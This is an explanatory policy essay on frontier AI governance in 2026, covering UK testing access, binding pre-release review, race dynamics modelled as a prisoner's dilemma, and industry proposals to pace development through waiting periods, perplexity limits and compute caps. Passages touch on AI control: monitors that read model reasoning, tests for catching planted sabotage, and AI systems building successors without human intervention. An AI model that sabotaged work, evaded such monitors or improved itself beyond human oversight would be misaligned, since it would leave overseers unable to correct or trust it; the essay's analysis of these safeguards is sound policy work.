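On 12 October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that recent progress in AI had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". The gap was most serious because risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. The institute's judgment is worth taking seriously because it has tested frontier models for three years and sees more of them than almost anyone outside the companies, though as a testing body it also has an interest in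 more testing.

AISI proposes working out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards. It said it was not seeking to impose requirements. This avoids writing rules too early, but it adds a stage before a standards process that already takes years.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British law. AISI has no statutory right to access models, developers need not show safety evidence before release, and nobody has a specific power to halt a deployment. The committee also found that Britain has never defined which harms and risks are acceptable. Without that definition, officials with the power to demand evidence would have to decide case by case how much is enough.

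A legal right of access would help AISI when a company didn't want its models tested, but it would help less when the US government restricted access. The most advanced models mostly come from American and Chinese companies, and the June order on Fable 5, as worded, would have barred AISI's British staff from using the model. If Britain demanded a model that the United States had forbidden a company to share, the company would probably delay its British launch. Britain's strongest threat is to keep a model out of its own market, but that would also prevent British hospitals and businesses from using it.

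Requiring companies to give access might also make them less open. They now tell AISI about weaknesses partly because it can't punish them. Parliament could reduce this problem by keeping AISI as a tester and giving a separate regulator the power to require access and act on the findings. Companies would still know that the regulator received the findings, but AISI's researchers would not decide fines.

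Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI depend less on early access and help build a British assurance industry, for example by setting requirements that testing firms must meet to work on critical infrastructure. A larger pool of qualified testers would be useful under any of the three arrangements, but those testers would also need access to models.

In the meantime, companies continue to make voluntary pledges. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Such principles may influence how a company behaves, but AISI still needs the company's consent to test a model.

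### The case for binding review

Under binding review, a developer could not release certain models until an authority had accepted the evidence. The main argument for binding review is that voluntary access is least reliable when a company and its reviewers disagree, which is when review matters most. Requiring acceptance before release also matters more for models that people can download, because nobody can recall the files.

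Some of the groundwork exists. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order rules out an "FDA for AI" but creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which such an agency would need. Anthropic, while objecting to the U.S. order to suspend access to Fable 5, also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026)).

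Opponents argue that existing cooperation is enough. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models to the Commerce Department's testers since 2024, and warns that officials could delay a model to extract political concessions. The danger is real, but an unpublished process carries the same risk with fewer protections. A statute could require officials to give written reasons for their decisions and let companies appeal to a court. In the United States, such a system would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, as the legal journal Just Security notes.

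Another objection is that review favours large firms. Kristian Stout warns in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even the voluntary process could protect incumbents and slow innovation. If preparing for a review cost $5 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of its revenue, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties. That works as long as small companies don't build the most dangerous models. A threshold based on what a model can do would apply to dangerous models from companies of any size, but the authority would have to test a model first to know whether it met the threshold.

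Delay also has drawbacks, especially for models that help defenders find and repair flaws in their own software. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about a fifth in 30 days and by about three quarters in 90, so a company that waited 90 days would launch against competitors that had improved by that much, unless they had to wait too. Stratfor argues that American restrictions could give Chinese developers a victory.

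The AI Security Institute found that leading open models, two of them Chinese, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 30-day review would use up at most a quarter of the closed models' lead, while a 90-day review could use up three quarters. Even if a government blocks a closed model because of its hacking skills, an open model with similar skills may be available within months. The delay would still give defenders time to repair their systems, but that is a smaller benefit than keeping the ability out of reach.

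The objection about competence depends on how often reviewers are wrong. Suppose an authority reviews 200 models, of which ten are truly too dangerous to release:

| Reviewers | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Weak: catch 60% of dangerous models, reject 10% of safe ones | 6 | 4 | 19 |
| Strong: catch 90% of dangerous models, reject 2% of safe ones | 9 | 1 | About 4 |

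With weak reviewers, three out of four rejections are mistakes, but the reviews still prevent six dangerous releases. If waiting itself did no harm, even this review would be worthwhile as long as a dangerous release did more than about three times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe model. That condition is easy to meet for a model that could help cause mass casualties, but not for one that might give poor tax advice. This favours binding review for a few severe risks and publishing or filing safety arguments for the rest.

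An authority also has reason to hire its reviewers before the law takes effect. Suppose it can examine 20 models a year and receives 30. If the law lets developers go ahead once a deadline passes, a third of the models will go on sale without a decision. If the law makes developers wait for a decision, the backlog will grow by ten models a year, including safe ones.

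## Proposals to tie the pace of development to safety evidence

Most current rules take effect when a developer releases a model. In 2026, people inside the leading companies began to argue for slowing development itself. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic reason: safety work takes time at each stage. But a company that stops to gather evidence may fall behind one that doesn't, so companies may rush even if they would all prefer to go slower.

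### Why a company may not wait alone

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model and must decide simultaneously whether to finish the safety checks or skip them. They compete for $10 billion in profit. If both make the same choice, each gets $5 billion. If only one skips the checks, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each model released without the full checks has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs each company $10 billion in lost trust, an expected loss of $1 billion per company.

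The table shows the expected results in billions of dollars, with A's first:

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| A rushes | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B waits, A earns 7 by rushing and 5 by waiting. If B rushes, A earns 3 by rushing and 1 by waiting. A does better by rushing either way, and so does B. Both therefore rush and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading developers in July.

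The example assumes that the companies care only about profit, decide once, know all the figures and can't make a binding deal. It also assumes that the checks remove the risk completely, which real checks don't.

A rule that binds both companies changes the result. If rushing always led to a fine of more than $2 billion, each company would do better by waiting, whatever the other did. If the regulator caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small to change either company's choice.

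The law could instead make a company that rushed pay for all the harm from an accident, including harm to its rival and the public. Rushing brings in $3 billion of extra business in either column, so a company would wait only if it expected to pay more than that. If its leaders believed there was a 10% chance of a $40 billion accident, they would expect to pay $4 billion and would wait. If they believed the chance was 5%, they would expect to pay $2 billion and would rush. A company also can't pay more than it has, so liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay.

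In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early formal model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can gain speed by giving up safety. The danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also grows when teams know more about each other's progress, which is a problem for any proposal that has companies publish how advanced their models are.

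Real companies decide many times, so they can respond to each other. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that one company stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody follows. In the example, trying this for one round would cost A $2 billion, because it would earn $1 billion instead of $3 billion. Each later round in which both companies waited would gain it $2 billion. If cooperation would last five rounds, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than one in five. However, it is hard to tell whether a rival has really paused, and Irving notes that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence.

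### Anthropic's change of policy

Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model's abilities called for stronger security than the company had, and resume once that security was in place. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR took the change as a sign that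 methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models can do.

Anthropic's reasoning matches the table. A company that promises to wait whatever happens may end up with 1 while its rival gets 7.

Later events fit less well, because each of the two leading companies briefly waited alone. OpenAI stopped some training in August and again in September. Its leaders wrote that the second pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", in an essay quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Both pauses followed incidents that had presumably raised OpenAI's estimate of the chance of an accident.

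Anthropic's chief executive offers another explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes a "Race to the Top" where good practices attract staff and rivals copy them. New employees tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies become more interested in it. In the example, a company would wait if a reputation for care were worth more than $2 billion.

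Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once, and that its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate".

### Three proposals from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask for the ability to slow down but leave open when to use it. OpenAI endorsed this in similar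 terms, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. The November essay outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside tests, and would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public".

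The most specific part of the plan is a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could extend. During this period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people understanding or intervening. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) quotes and supports this part of the plan but wants a longer wait.

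OpenAI, through its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on "common limits" that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

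| Proposal | What triggers a delay | Evidence needed to go on | Judge | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | None, only time | An agency can extend it | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Amodei's power to block | Unacceptable risk to the public | Risk assessments and outside tests | Government, by a defined process | No fixed limit |
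| OpenAI's common limits | A shared measure of ability reaches a set level | A milestone in monitoring | No outside judge named | Until the milestone |

### The difficulty of agreeing on a measure

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. For each of $N$ text fragments, the model gives some probability $p_i$ to the fragment that actually comes next. The loss is

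$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and perplexity is $e^L$. OpenAI measures it on private code that it keeps out of training. Its loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. At about 0.76, or 2.1, models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

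The companies' scores are not comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more fragments per word than OpenAI, so each fragment is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 240. A company that splits the file into 300 fragments would report a loss of 0.80 per fragment, and one that splits it into 400 would report 0.60. Only the second score would fall below a limit of 0.70.

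Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this, but each company also tests on its own code. An outside evaluator could run the same secret file through every model if the companies gave it access to models at that early stage.

In a reply on 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued that if a limit covered only the early stage of training, companies would expand reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path" (The Rupture Brief reports the exchange). GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability because of differences in later training. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could allow a broader test, but nobody has specified one.

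In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still think a simple limit on pre-training loss would help. A company could game the limit, but less easily than it could game a promise to write an adequate safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose having companies disclose how they use their computing power, having an auditor check the figures, and capping the share that goes to research on new capabilities. In one example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of rapid AI self-improvement by a year.

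Such a cap depends on auditors finding all the computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could evade almost any limit by doing forbidden work on unmonitored machines. Amodei's waiting period also depends on verification, since someone has to establish which model helped with which research.

By December, several proposals included numbers, so Leicht's objection in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice was too strong. But the companies did not agree on which number to use.

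### Capture, foreign rivals and antitrust law

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company that helps write the rules can favour itself. The waiting period is an odd choice for that purpose, though, since it most disadvantages whichever company has the best model for AI research. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes any weakening of liability. The plan's testing and audit requirements are easier to use against small rivals.

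Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects capture at a later stage, when auditors review safety cases. If a company may continue whenever auditors accept its safety case, and nobody knows what a convincing case for a dangerous model looks like, the auditors will be under heavy pressure to approve it. Dangerous work would then continue "with a stamp of approval". Auditors could also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A fixed waiting period or a cap on computing leaves auditors less discretion.

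Foreign competition limits how long an American delay can last. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months. Lifland's model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. That might use up most of the lead. AI Futures Project replies that China would slow down too, because the American models its companies could copy or steal would be less capable. This seems plausible, but it is unclear how much of the lead it would preserve.

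Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not "build AI first", and he would combine a slower pace with export controls and talks with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the lead allows, and so probably requires an international agreement. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, which no existing test can settle.

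Antitrust law creates a different obstacle. In the payoff table, both companies gain if they agree to wait, but customers get new products later. A court could see this as competitors agreeing to restrict supply. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

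Both positions can be right, because they concern different steps. A company can lengthen its own tests without consulting rivals, and a law that imposes a waiting period involves no agreement between companies. OpenAI's common limits are more open to antitrust challenge, since rival companies would promise each other not to build better models. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could let companies share test methods and incident reports, but it probably would not protect a joint promise to stop development.

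Legislation would avoid that problem, but Congress would have to pass it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) adds that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

### What a delay would cost

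wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on rapidly growing investment. A pause would frighten investors, the money might not return, and humanity could lose the benefits of advanced AI for good. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of never restarting low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that valuable.

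The objection carries some weight against a limit with no end date but little against the waiting period, because a company could sell a new model, and doctors and scientists could use it, while its own researchers waited. An economist's model also suggests that safety research can get more computing power without slowing capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking that computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, early safety research using customers' share lowers the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers would have less computing power in the meantime. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly computing power produces knowledge about safety.

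### Whether voluntary steps are enough

In early September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped "voluntary slowdowns" would become common until shared standards existed (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

Anthropic has since begun what Amodei calls an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed a major training run by six weeks.

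Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Even if six more generations of models each waited 14 days, the delay would total only 84 days. Lifland's model estimates shorter delays, about two weeks for the automation of AI research and four weeks for office work, because researchers can keep using older models. It puts the effect of postponing the training run at two or three days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low.

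Lifland nonetheless calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible", partly because it serves as practice. Anthropic will learn how to keep a model away from its own researchers, and outsiders can see whether it does so. But the payoff table suggests that voluntary waits will stay short, since each extra week adds to rivals' advantage.

### Better evidence or only more time

The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would provide five extra months at most.

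Even so, 60 to 90 days includes 43 to 64 weekdays, which is two to three times the 20 business days in the European code and leaves time for much deeper tests. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case also took about three months. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten weekdays, the same number METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

A waiting period does not itself require anyone to run those tests, so the improvement depends on the rest of Amodei's plan, especially mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. It also depends on having enough people to do the testing. If three companies finish new models in the same month, the same few organisations will have to test all three. A longer wait gives each team more time per model, but it reduces the number of models to test only to the extent that it slows development. Irving's pause would do more to relieve the staff shortage because capability researchers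 would move to safety work, though some would need training before they could review a safety case.

OpenAI's limits tie the pace of development to evidence most directly, since development would continue only after monitoring had improved. The milestone has to be hard to reach by relabelling an existing method. "A successor" to today's monitors could mean a tool that catches 99% of planted sabotage in an outside test, or an existing tool with a new name. The companies would have to agree on the test before reaching the limit, and an outside party would have to judge the result.

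Westover thinks it is unwise to wait for such evidence before slowing down, because good methods for assessing risk may take too long to develop, and slowing down may itself take longer than expected. In the meantime, Westover suggests barring models less than six months old from AI research, regardless of their safety cases. This rule would slow some harmless work, but it could take effect before good assessment methods exist. AI Futures Project, which published Westover's essay, had earlier called a well-run system of risk limits the ideal, because it would let companies go faster whenever they had shown that it was safe. It also proposed starting with simpler limits while assessors learned to assess risk.

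The employees' statement would not cause any delay by itself. But if the government acted on it by paying for shared tests and training auditors, this would add the people and methods that the other proposals rely on.
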